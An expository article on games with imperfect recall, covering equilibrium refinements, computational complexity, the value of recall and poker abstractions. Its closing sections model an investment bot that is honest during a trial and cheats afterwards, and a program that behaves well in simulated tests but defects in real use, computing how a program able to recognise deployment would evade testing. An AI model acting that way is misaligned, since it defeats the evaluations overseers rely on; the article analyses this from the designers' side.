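A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player could have gained by planning differently, so it can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. In an example from Lambert and colleagues, player 1 can end the game at once, which gives both players 1, or pass the move to player 2, who chooses between 2 for both and 0 for both. If player 2 plans to choose 0, player 1 does best to end the game. Player 2 then never moves, so changing the plan would not raise player 2's payoff. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, although player 2 would choose 2 if given the move.

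Game theorists use two stricter concepts to exclude such threats.

- **Sequential equilibrium**, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson defined in 1982, consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at each information set about which of its histories has occurred. At every information set, including those that play never reaches, the player's strategy must maximize their expected payoff for the rest of the game, given that belief. The beliefs must also be ones that players could approach by Bayes' rule if everyone took every action with some small probability.
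- **Perfect equilibrium**, which Selten defined in 1975, starts from a game in which players make mistakes, so that every action has at least some small probability. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of such games as the mistakes become rarer and rarer.

Player 2's threat fails both tests. Choosing 0 is not optimal at player 2's information set, and if player 1 sometimes passes the move by mistake, planning to choose 0 lowers player 2's expected payoff.

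With perfect recall, every perfect equilibrium is sequential (for suitable beliefs), and every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Both implications can fail without perfect recall.

### How the links break

The match-nature tree has no sequential equilibrium under the standard definition, for the same reason that it has no time-consistent strategy. The player wants the final choice to be L after left and R after right.

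The match-nature tree does have a perfect equilibrium, so a perfect equilibrium need not be sequential. Kline points out that Selten's existence proof for perfect equilibria uses perfect recall only to show that there is a Nash equilibrium when players make mistakes. A player with no opponents always has a best strategy, so every finite one-player game has a perfect equilibrium. In this tree, the perfect equilibrium is the best plan, which is to stop after left, continue after right and choose R.

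Kline uses two versions of another one-player tree to show that both links can fail. The payoffs below produce the results Kline describes. The player first chooses a or b. After a, they can stop for a payoff of 2 or go on to a final choice between L and R. After b, they go straight to the final choice. When they reach it, they no longer know whether they chose a or b. L gives 3 after a and 0 after b, while R gives 0 after a and 4 after b.

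The best plan is *b* followed by *R*, for a payoff of 4. The plan must also cover the case where the player chooses *a* by mistake. The player should then stop, because going on would lead to *R* and a payoff of 0. This plan is the only perfect equilibrium. It is not a sequential equilibrium, because a player who has chosen *a* could go on and choose *L* for a payoff of 3.

In the second version, chance chooses a or b with equal probability, and R after b yields only 2. The only sequential equilibrium is to go on after a and then choose L. After a, this yields 3, the highest payoff available. At the final choice, both histories are equally likely, so L yields 1.5 on average and R yields 1. But the player would get 2 every time by stopping after a and choosing R after b, so the sequential equilibrium is not a Nash equilibrium.

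The second link also fails in the absentminded driver's tree. Under the frequency rule, the time-consistent plan to leave with probability 5/9 is a sequential equilibrium, although it is not the best plan. Halpern and Pass overlook this equilibrium when they write that the tree has none.

Kline also proves that each of these implications holds under a condition weaker than perfect recall. Perfect equilibria are sequential if every player has "occurrence memory", which means that players may forget what they did but not which information sets they passed through. Sequential equilibria are Nash equilibria if every player has A-loss recall. A-loss recall does not ensure that perfect equilibria are sequential, since the tree in which the player chooses a or b satisfies it. Perfect equilibria are Nash equilibria whatever the players forget. Kline attributes the failures to the fact that players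 maximize over the rest of the game in a sequential equilibrium, but over the whole game in a perfect or Nash equilibrium.

### Halpern and Pass: changes that respect the information sets

Halpern and Pass still require a strategy to be optimal at every information set, but they restrict the alternatives it is compared with. In their main definition, players commit to a strategy before the game. Choosing L after left and R after right in the match-nature tree is not a strategy, because the two histories are in the same information set, so Halpern and Pass do not count it as an available improvement.

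They allow mixtures of behavioral strategies and assume that players remember which one they drew. They define a belief as the probability that play reaches a history at some point, given that it reaches the information set, rather than the probability of being at that history now. For a driver who leaves at each exit with probability 1/3, this is 1 for the first exit and 2/3 for the second. These probabilities may add up to more than 1, but those for first visits must add up to exactly 1. The player evaluates a plan starting from the first visit. The driver's trip therefore has the same value at an exit as before setting out, and leaving with probability 1/3 remains optimal.

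A player at information set I may change the action there and at any information set J that comes entirely after I, meaning that every history in J extends some history in I. In the match-nature tree, one history at the final choice comes after right, so the final choice does not come entirely after x₁, the information set after left. A player at x₁ can reconsider only whether to stop. Continuing would lead to R and a payoff of −6, so the best plan passes the test.

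However, so does the inferior plan that passed Battigalli's test (continue after left, stop after right and choose L), which averages 2.5. Halpern and Pass therefore treat this version as preliminary. In their final definition, players also consider changes at several information sets together. The final choice does come entirely after x₁ and x₂ taken together, so the player can compare the inferior plan with the best one and reject it.

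Halpern and Pass prove that every finite game has a sequential equilibrium in this sense, and that the definition agrees with the standard one under perfect recall. Every perfect equilibrium is again sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is again a Nash equilibrium, because players may consider changes at all their information sets at once.

The drawback is that "optimal" has a weaker meaning. A player who has seen chance go left would still rather continue and choose L, but the definition excludes this comparison because of the payoff after right, which no longer matters to that player.

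### A chance to reconsider

For players who can change plans during the game, Halpern and Pass offer a second, "interim" notion. They argue that allowing a forgetful player to reconsider amounts to changing the game, so they build the new game. Before each move, with some small probability ε, chance gives the player an opportunity to reconsider. This can happen only once. Players remember having had the opportunity and what they decided, so their later moves belong to new information sets.

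Halpern and Pass then apply their main definition to the enlarged game and let ε shrink to zero. The driver leaves with probability 1/3 when not reconsidering and 2/3 when reconsidering. In the match-nature tree, a player who sees left normally stops, but one who gets to reconsider continues and chooses L. Halpern and Pass see no inconsistency in this, because the player acts differently at different information sets.

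A strategy is an interim equilibrium of the original game if, in the limit, reconsidering does not change what players do. With perfect recall, the interim notion agrees with the main one. Neither the driver's tree nor the match-nature tree has an interim equilibrium, so the notion does not solve the existence problem. It also depends on players remembering that they reconsidered. If they forget, the new histories go back into the old information sets, and the same construction leads to the sequential concept of Lambert and colleagues.

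### Hillas and Kvasov: beliefs about strategies

Hillas and Kvasov think the economists who defined these concepts restricted them to games with perfect recall because they knew the definitions would otherwise be wrong. In Hillas and Kvasov's version, players have beliefs about strategies, because beliefs about histories may not contain enough information.

In one of their examples, player 1 can choose X, which ends the game and gives both players 4, or choose T or B. After T or B, player 2 moves without knowing which it was. Player 1 then forgets the first choice and chooses U or D. Player 1 gets 2 from T followed by D, or from B followed by U, whatever player 2 does, and so would rather choose X than plan either. T followed by U and B followed by D can each give player 1 a payoff of 5. Player 2 should therefore expect U if player 1 chose T, and D if player 1 chose B. A belief about player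 1's whole strategy can express this expectation, but a probability for T and a single probability for U cannot. Halpern and Pass added beliefs about other players' strategies to their own definition after Hillas persuaded them that these were necessary.

Hillas and Kvasov let a player consider changing actions at any collection of the player's information sets, while keeping actions elsewhere fixed. The player must judge the change over all plays that reach at least one set in the collection.

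Suppose a player in the match-nature tree has the best plan and considers switching to "continue" at x₁ and L at the final choice, so the collection consists of these two information sets. Under the best plan, play reaches x₁ if chance goes left and the final choice if it goes right, so the player must count both cases. The switch would yield 3 after left and −2 after right, an average of 0.5, while the best plan averages 3 and therefore passes. The plan that averages 2.5 fails because the player can consider changing the actions at all three information sets.

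Hillas and Kvasov prove that a sequential equilibrium in their sense always exists in games without absentmindedness. In games with perfect recall, their equilibria are outcome-equivalent to the standard ones. They also state in their 2018 working paper that equilibria exist in games with absentmindedness, but they give no proof.

According to Halpern and Pass, their definition is equivalent to that of Hillas and Kvasov when nobody is absentminded. They use a one-player example to show how the two can differ when a player is absentminded. The player first chooses L, which ends the game with a payoff of 2, or R, which leads to a second information set. There, r ends the game with a payoff of 1, while ℓ leads back to the first information set. On this second visit, which the player cannot tell from the first, L gives a payoff of 0 and R gives 1.5.

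The player should choose L at the start under both definitions, but the definitions differ on what the player should plan to do at the second information set, which the player can reach only by mistake. Halpern and Pass assume that the player will return to the plan and choose L on the next visit. Choosing ℓ would then lead to 0, so the player should choose r. Under Hillas and Kvasov's definition, a player who reaches that set should conclude that they are someone who chooses R. They would choose R again, so ℓ is worth 1.5 and is better than r.

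Absentmindedness also makes it less clear what a small mistake is. Hillas and Kvasov imagine a driver who cares only about getting home. The driver therefore tosses a fair coin at each exit and gets home one time in four. A second player, who has seen nothing, bets on whether the driver got home, at odds that make both bets equally good when the probability is exactly 1/4. If allowing for mistakes only means that every action must have at least some small probability, the coin tosses already satisfy this, and the second player may bet either way. If it means that the driver might draw some other behavioral strategy before setting out, the probability of getting home falls below 1/4, and the second player must bet that the driver did not get home.

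### Lambert and colleagues: one action at a time

Lambert and colleagues extend the modified multiself approach to games with several players. Each player controls only the present action, and beliefs follow the frequency rule. They use this approach to define "multiselves" versions of the standard concepts, including sequential and perfect equilibrium.

Unlike the other two approaches, theirs does not need players to randomize before the game. This matters because ordinary equilibria in behavioral strategies may not exist when players forget. Lambert and colleagues extend their game of the driver and the policeman by adding two moves before the motorway. The driver can surrender, which gives both players 0, or try to escape. If the driver tries, the policeman can cause a collision, in which each loses 1, or let the chase begin. In one Nash equilibrium, the driver surrenders for fear of a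 collision, but the threat is not credible. The game has no sequential or perfect equilibrium in behavioral strategies, because the chase has no Nash equilibrium in behavioral strategies.

The game does have a multiselves perfect equilibrium. The driver tries to escape, the policeman lets the chase begin, and the driver then continues with probability 62 per cent at each exit. The policeman waits at the first exit with probability 45 per cent. The driver cannot tell which exit it is, but leaving and continuing offer the same chance of escape, so the driver has no reason to change any single action.

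In the multiselves equilibrium, however, the driver escapes only 38 per cent of the time. A driver who planned from the start to leave at the first exit would escape 55 per cent of the time against the same policeman, so the multiselves equilibrium is not a Nash equilibrium in the ordinary sense.

Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has a multiselves perfect equilibrium, using a generalization of Gilboa's two-agent game:

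- They sort the histories in each information set by how many times the player has visited the set before, and assign a separate agent to each group.
- Chance shuffles the agents who belong to the same information set, so none of them knows how many visits have come before.
- Each agent has only one information set and meets it at most once in any play. The new game therefore has perfect recall.
- By adapting Nash's original proof, they show that the new game has a perfect equilibrium in which all agents from the same information set use the same strategy. Together, these strategies form a behavioral strategy for each player in the original game.

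In their framework, every multiselves perfect equilibrium is also a multiselves sequential equilibrium, and with perfect recall each coincides with its standard counterpart. The existence proof relies on the frequency rule, and Lambert and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other beliefs.

### Three verdicts on one tree

The definitions give different results for the match-nature tree.

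| Plan | Average payoff | Standard sequential equilibrium | Halpern and Pass; Hillas and Kvasov | Lambert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after left; continue after right and choose R | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continue after left and choose L; stop after right | 2.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Always stop; toss a fair coin if the final choice ever comes | 2 | No | No | Yes |

The third plan passes the multiselves test because play reaches the final choice only by mistake. If two in five of these mistakes happen after left, L and R both average 0, so the player is willing to toss a coin between them. Given the coin toss, continuing would average −1.5 after left and 1 after right, so stopping for 2 is better either way. No change to a single action helps, although changing two together would raise the average to 3.

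This test is too permissive for one person who plans alone and can stick to the plan. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts are less relevant when players have more control over their future actions. They consider the concepts particularly suitable for Isbell's organisations when the members share a goal but cannot coordinate. If the members can agree on a plan beforehand, the definitions of Halpern and Pass and of Hillas and Kvasov fit better.

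In the driver's tree, all three approaches recommend leaving with probability 1/3.

### A separate agent for every information set

In a game without absentmindedness, the construction used by Lambert and colleagues assigns one agent to each information set. All of a player's agents have the same payoffs as the player but choose independently. Kuhn had already described this "agent game". Selten proved in 1975 that a game with perfect recall has the same perfect equilibria as its agent game.

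*Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* proves the converse, so perfect recall is necessary and sufficient for the two sets of perfect equilibria to coincide for all payoffs. Without perfect recall, the sets differ for some payoffs, though they may still coincide for others.

In the forgotten-move tree, for example, the player gets 1 for L and l, 2 for R and r, and 0 otherwise. In the agent game, L and l form a perfect equilibrium, because each agent does best to match the other even if the other occasionally makes a mistake. In the original game, the player controls both choices and would switch to R and r.

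If the player remembered the first choice, one agent would make the second choice after L and another would make it after R. The agent after R might plan to choose l as long as play never reached that agent. But once the first agent sometimes chooses R by mistake, the agent after R has a reason to choose r. The first agent then does better by choosing R, and the inferior equilibrium disappears.

Because its proof needs only pure strategies for the forgetful player, the dissertation also concludes that an equilibrium may not be perfect in the original game even when each agent effectively knows what the earlier agents did and learned. For example, when the agents play L and l, the second agent can infer from the equilibrium that the first chose L. With perfect recall, the second agent could also notice if the first had chosen R, and respond with r.

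## How much harder is a game to solve, and how much is lost, when players forget?

With perfect recall, a computer can find optimal play in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree. Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm for this and proved that the problem becomes NP-hard if a player forgets. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

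### One weight for each sequence

The obvious way to solve a game is to list every pure strategy, but their number grows exponentially. With perfect recall, a player can instead assign a weight to each sequence of their own actions. The weight is the product of the probabilities of the actions in the sequence. In the card game, let f, b, s and d be player 1's weights for folding, betting, betting and then staying single, and betting and then doubling. A subscript H or L gives the card. The weights cannot be negative, and they must satisfy four equations:

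- f_H + b_H = 1
- s_H + d_H = b_H
- f_L + b_L = 1
- s_L + d_L = b_L

The second equation is possible because every history in H₂ follows the same sequence, a bet with a high card, so the weight b_H is divided between the two actions at H₂. Any weights that satisfy the equations correspond to a behavioral strategy. For example, the probability of doubling at L₂ is d_L / b_L.

Player 1's expected payoff is linear in these weights:

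- If player 2 accepts, it is ½(−f_H + 2s_H + 4d_H − f_L − 2s_L − 4d_L).
- If player 2 declines, it is ½(−f_H + b_H − f_L + b_L).

To find the best guarantee, player 1 maximizes a number v that is no larger than either payoff, subject to the four equations. This is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. The solution is to bet with both cards and double only with the high one, which gives v = 1. When player 2 has several information sets, the program needs one inequality for each of player 2's sequences.

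Koller, Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel used this representation to write any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall as a linear program about as large as the tree. Carminati and colleagues credit the idea to Romanovskii and say von Stengel rediscovered it. If the card game had 52 different cards, player 1 would have 4⁵² pure strategies, about 2 × 10³¹, but the linear program would need only 208 weights for player 1.

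### When the weights become products

If player 1 forgets the card after betting, the probability of doubling, m, must be the same for both cards. The weights must then satisfy d_H = b_H × m and d_L = b_L × m. These equations multiply two unknowns, so the program is no longer linear. Using mixed strategies would make it linear again, but its variables would then be the probabilities of the pure strategies, and there may be exponentially many of them.

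With behavioral strategies, a forgetful player's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of their actions, such as the driver's 4p − 3p². *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that, conversely, every polynomial is the expected payoff of some one-player game. For example, 2x²y − 3yz is the expected payoff of a game in which chance chooses between two branches with equal probability, and x, y and z are the probabilities of continuing at three information sets. On one branch, the player gets 4 for continuing twice at the first information set and once at the second. On the other, the player gets −6 for continuing once at the second information set and once at the third. All other endings give 0. Finding an optimal strategy in such games is therefore as hard as maximizing polynomials in general.

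The problem is hard even without absentmindedness. Suppose chance picks a clause at random from a list of logical clauses, each with three different variables, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The player isn't told which clause was picked, but sees its variables one at a time and calls each one true or false, forgetting the earlier ones. The payoff is 1 if the answers make the clause true and 0 otherwise. There is one information set for each variable, so a pure strategy assigns a truth value to every variable. The player can be sure of getting 1 only if some assignment makes all the clauses true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is 3-SAT, a classic NP-hard problem.

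Accepting an approximate answer does not make the problem much easier. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, when payoffs range from 0 to 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which the player can reach a target from games in which every plan misses it by some fixed amount below 1/8. In the clause game, a player who answers at random already makes seven-eighths of the clauses true on average.

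Megiddo and Koller found that the best strategy may also involve irrational numbers. For example, the driver trying to escape from the policeman gets the best guarantee from a behavioral strategy by continuing with probability p, where p² = 1 − p, so p = (√5 − 1)/2.

### Which problems are hard

Because the best plan can be hard to find, researchers also study two weaker standards, named after theories of rational choice. A plan is a CDT equilibrium (after causal decision theory) if it passes Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiself test, meaning that the player cannot gain by changing her action on a single visit to an information set. It is an EDT equilibrium (after evidential decision theory) if she cannot gain by making the same change on every visit to one information set. The two standards differ only when a player is absentminded.

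Suppose a driver's home is at the third of three identical exits and every other ending has a payoff of 0. Always leaving is a CDT equilibrium, because a driver who continued once would still leave at the next exit. It is not an EDT equilibrium, because a driver who continued with probability 2/3 at every exit would sometimes get home.

For a player acting alone, all three standards describe points on the payoff polynomial. The best plan is its highest point. At an EDT equilibrium, no change to the probabilities at one information set raises the payoff. At a CDT equilibrium, the payoff has no upward slope in any direction the probabilities can change, although moving further might raise it. Every best plan is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium.

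*Imperfect-Recall Games* brings together the following results, all for approximate solutions of high precision.

| Standard | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, or Nash equilibrium in behavioral strategies | Deciding whether a target payoff is attainable: NP-complete | Deciding whether one exists: Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| EDT equilibrium | Finding one: PLS-complete if the number of actions per information set is fixed | Deciding whether one exists: Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
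| CDT equilibrium | Finding one: CLS-complete | Finding one: PPAD-complete |

"Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that would remain difficult even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. The goal in a PLS problem is to find a solution that no single step can improve, and in a CLS problem it is to find the kind of point where gradient descent stops. PPAD contains the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game with perfect recall. Researchers believe that problems in PLS, CLS and PPAD are easier than NP-hard problems.

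CDT equilibria are therefore the easiest to find, and unlike the other two kinds, they always exist when there are several players. For a single player, a computer can find one to lower precision in polynomial time. But the result can be arbitrarily bad. In the forgotten-move tree, planning L and l is a CDT equilibrium with a payoff of 1, however large the payoff from R and r.

Removing chance moves does not make these problems easier, because an absentminded player can replace a coin toss. Suppose a player must choose heads or tails twice and cannot tell the two occasions apart. Heads then tails leads to one part of the game, tails then heads leads to another, and choosing the same side twice pays 0. If both parts have positive payoffs, the player does best by tossing a fair coin each time, which makes the two parts equally likely.

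The difficulty also depends on whether players use mixed or behavioral strategies. Carminati and colleagues study zero-sum games in which both players forget but can keep track of time. Finding the best guarantee is again Σ₂ᵖ-complete in behavioral strategies, but in mixed strategies it is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe is smaller.

### Reordering, conversion and search

Some games with imperfect recall can be rearranged into games that are easier to solve. The payoff polynomial multiplies the probabilities along each path, and the order of multiplication does not matter, so Gimbert and colleagues can reorder a player's moves without changing the polynomial. In the game where Alice can tell a 2 from the other faces of the die and Bob sees nothing, they let Bob choose first. The team then forgets only Bob's choice when Alice moves, so the new tree has A-loss recall. One-player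 games with A-loss recall can be solved in polynomial time, and there is a fast test for whether such a rearrangement exists.

The method does not work for every tree. Gimbert and colleagues also show how to convert any tree without absentmindedness into one with A-loss recall, but the new tree can be exponentially larger. Having an opponent also makes the problem harder. Finding the best guarantee for a player with A-loss recall is NP-hard even if the opponent has perfect recall.

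Carminati and colleagues convert two-player zero-sum games with imperfect recall into equivalent games with perfect recall, so that standard methods apply. The converted game can be exponentially larger, but they also give a more compact way to represent its strategies. For a tree with N histories and at most b actions at each move, the size of this representation is at most proportional to N(b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹, where k measures how much a player can forget. For a team, k measures how much the members' information differs. The method is fastest when k is small.

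Another approach is to work directly with the payoff polynomial. For the driver,

4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)².

A square is never negative, so this equation proves that no plan averages more than 4/3. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, search for proofs of this kind in larger games. Their method solves a series of larger and larger optimization problems, whose answers approach the true optimum. For a single player without absentmindedness, it reaches the exact answer after a number of steps that depends on the number of information sets. The first step is enough for some games whose payoff function is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, and the driver's game is one of these. But *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) shows that checking whether a game is concave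 is hard in general.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on 61 one-player problems, some with more than 20 million histories. Gurobi, a commercial solver, guarantees the best plan if it finishes, but it did so on only 28 per cent of the problems. The other methods looked for CDT equilibria. One of these was a version of regret matching, which keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current strategy and favours the actions with the highest totals. It converged on 90 per cent of the problems, compared with 72 per cent for ordinary gradient descent, and matched the highest payoff found by any method on about 70 per cent, compared with 44 per cent. In a selection of problems for which Gurobi had established the best payoff, the faster methods reached it too. However, the paper also gives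 an example in which all the faster methods stop at an arbitrarily bad plan.

### The value of recall

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much a player loses by forgetting. They split each of the player's information sets so that histories with different records are in different sets, and change nothing else. The value of recall is the player's payoff in the new game divided by the payoff in the original one:

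value of recall = payoff with perfect recall / payoff without it.

The absentminded driver averages 4/3 with the best plan. With perfect recall, the driver would always get home, for a payoff of 4. The value of recall is therefore 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3.

Splitting the information sets restores only what the player once knew. In the game with Alice, Bob and the die, Bob would know what Alice saw and chose if he had perfect recall, but neither of them would learn whether the die shows 0 or 1. They could win every time if they saw the die, but with perfect recall alone they would still win only two times in three, so the value of recall is 1.

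For a single player with the best plan, Berker and colleagues trace every loss to absentmindedness or chance moves, either of which can make the ratio arbitrarily large. To show the effect of absentmindedness, they describe a player who must choose L in the first half of a series of rounds and R in the second half, but whose memory resets every round. The payoff is 1 for getting the whole series right and 0 otherwise, so the best plan is to toss a fair coin each round.

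In their example for chance moves, a player sees one of n equally likely signals and has to name it twice, but forgets it after naming it once and has to guess the second time.

| Game | Best payoff without recall | With recall | Value of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten-move tree | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Absentminded driver | 4/3 | 4 | 3 |
| Four rounds with memory resets | 1/16 | 1 | 16 |
| Naming one of ten signals twice | 1/10 | 1 | 10 |

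Berker and colleagues also derive upper limits on the value of recall from the shape of the tree. To get home, the driver has to continue once and leave once at the same information set, which happens with probability at most 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The value of recall therefore cannot exceed 4, whatever the three payoffs are. The driver's actual loss is smaller because the best plan sometimes leads to the motel, which also pays something. If the only chance move has n outcomes and there is no absentmindedness, the limit is n, since a forgetful player can prepare for the single most valuable outcome. When a tree has both absentmindedness and a chance move, the two limits multiply.

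The ratio depends on where the payoff scale starts, which is a drawback in a measure. Adding 1 to each of the driver's payoffs changes no decision but reduces the value of recall from 3 to 15/7. Berker and colleagues require non-negative payoffs, but this does not remove the dependence.

Berker and colleagues prove that computing the value of recall is NP-hard even for one player. It is also NP-hard to choose which information sets to split when only a limited number of splits are possible, even if the best payoff of any one-player game can be looked up in a single step.

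### When better memory does harm

A better memory can leave everyone worse off. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice considers using an investment bot, starting with a free trial. The game ends if the bot cheats during the trial, but if it cheats afterwards, it can take all her money.

Suppose the bot gets 2 for being honest both times, 3 for cheating only after the trial, and 0 for cheating during it or if Alice walks away. A bot that cannot tell whether the trial is over, and is honest with probability c each time, expects

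2c² + 3c(1 − c) = 3c − c².

This is highest at c = 1, so the bot is always honest and Alice can trust it. A bot with perfect recall would be honest in the trial and then cheat. Alice foresees this and walks away, so both lose the benefits of the honest arrangement.

Under CDT and EDT equilibrium, perfect recall can even appear to hurt someone who is playing alone. Suppose a player chooses L or R twice and gets 1 for L then L, 0.1 for R then L, and 0 otherwise. If the player forgets the first choice, the only equilibrium is L both times. If the player remembers it, there is another equilibrium in which the player chooses R and then L, but would have chosen R after starting with L. Changing only the first choice to L would lower the payoff from 0.1 to 0, and changing only the choice after L would have no effect because play never reaches it.

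Berker and colleagues regard this as a defect of the two standards, because someone playing alone can always ignore what they remember. They remove the problem by also requiring a plan to hold up when the player makes small mistakes. With perfect recall, only optimal plans meet this requirement. But restoring only part of a player's memory can still introduce a worse equilibrium.

### Forgetting to save memory

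Programmers used to make poker programs forget earlier rounds so that the programs could distinguish more kinds of hand in the current one. Full-size poker is too large to solve directly, so they solved a smaller version that treated similar hands as identical. Suppose a program has room for 1,000 information sets in the third round of betting. If it remembers which of ten categories its hand was in during each of the first two rounds, it can distinguish only ten kinds of hand in the third, since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. If it forgets the earlier categories, it can distinguish 1,000.

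Gimbert and colleagues report that such forgetful versions did better than versions with perfect recall. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, the forgetful versions were a key part of the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em. These programs could ignore the usual difficulties of imperfect recall because the forgetful game was only an approximation of one with perfect recall.

Later work relied less on shrinking the whole game in advance. DeepStack, a program from 2017, worked out the next part of the game at each decision and used neural networks to estimate the value of what came after. ReBeL, which Facebook's researchers presented in 2020, learned its estimates by playing against itself.

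### Software that is reset, copied or simulated

Tewolde and colleagues argue that imperfect recall is a better model of some software than of people, because human forgetting is hard to predict, whereas a programmer can specify exactly what software deletes. Privacy rules are one reason to delete information. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues consider a medical system that looks for blood donors and has to erase everything it learned about unsuitable candidates, so it may later select someone it has already rejected.

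The same program can also run in many places at once. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a system that recommends content on many phones, which cannot communicate during the day. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, every user sees the same content and the designers learn little. Randomizing separately on each phone solves this, just as randomizing separately at each exit helps the driver.

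A third case is a program that developers test in simulation before using it in the real world. The test works only if the program cannot tell simulation from real use, so both belong to the same information set. The program must also forget earlier tests. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues include problems of this kind in their benchmark.

For example, suppose a program gets 10 for behaving badly in real use and 1 for behaving well. The developers run a test with probability 4/5. If the program passes, they run a second test with probability 4/5, and they never run more than two. Bad behaviour in a test ends the game with a payoff of 0. If the program behaves well with probability g each time, its expected payoff is

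(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²).

The first factor is the average payoff in real use, and the second is the probability of reaching it. The best plan is to behave well about 55 per cent of the time, which gives an average of 2.43. The program then reaches real use and behaves badly there in 22 per cent of cases, whereas without tests it would always do so.

A program that could count its earlier decisions would earn a much higher payoff. It would behave well at the first two decisions for the chance of a payoff of 10. After passing two tests, it could identify the third decision as real and behave badly. It would average 6.76, so the value of recall is about 2.8. The developers therefore have good reason to make sure the program forgets.
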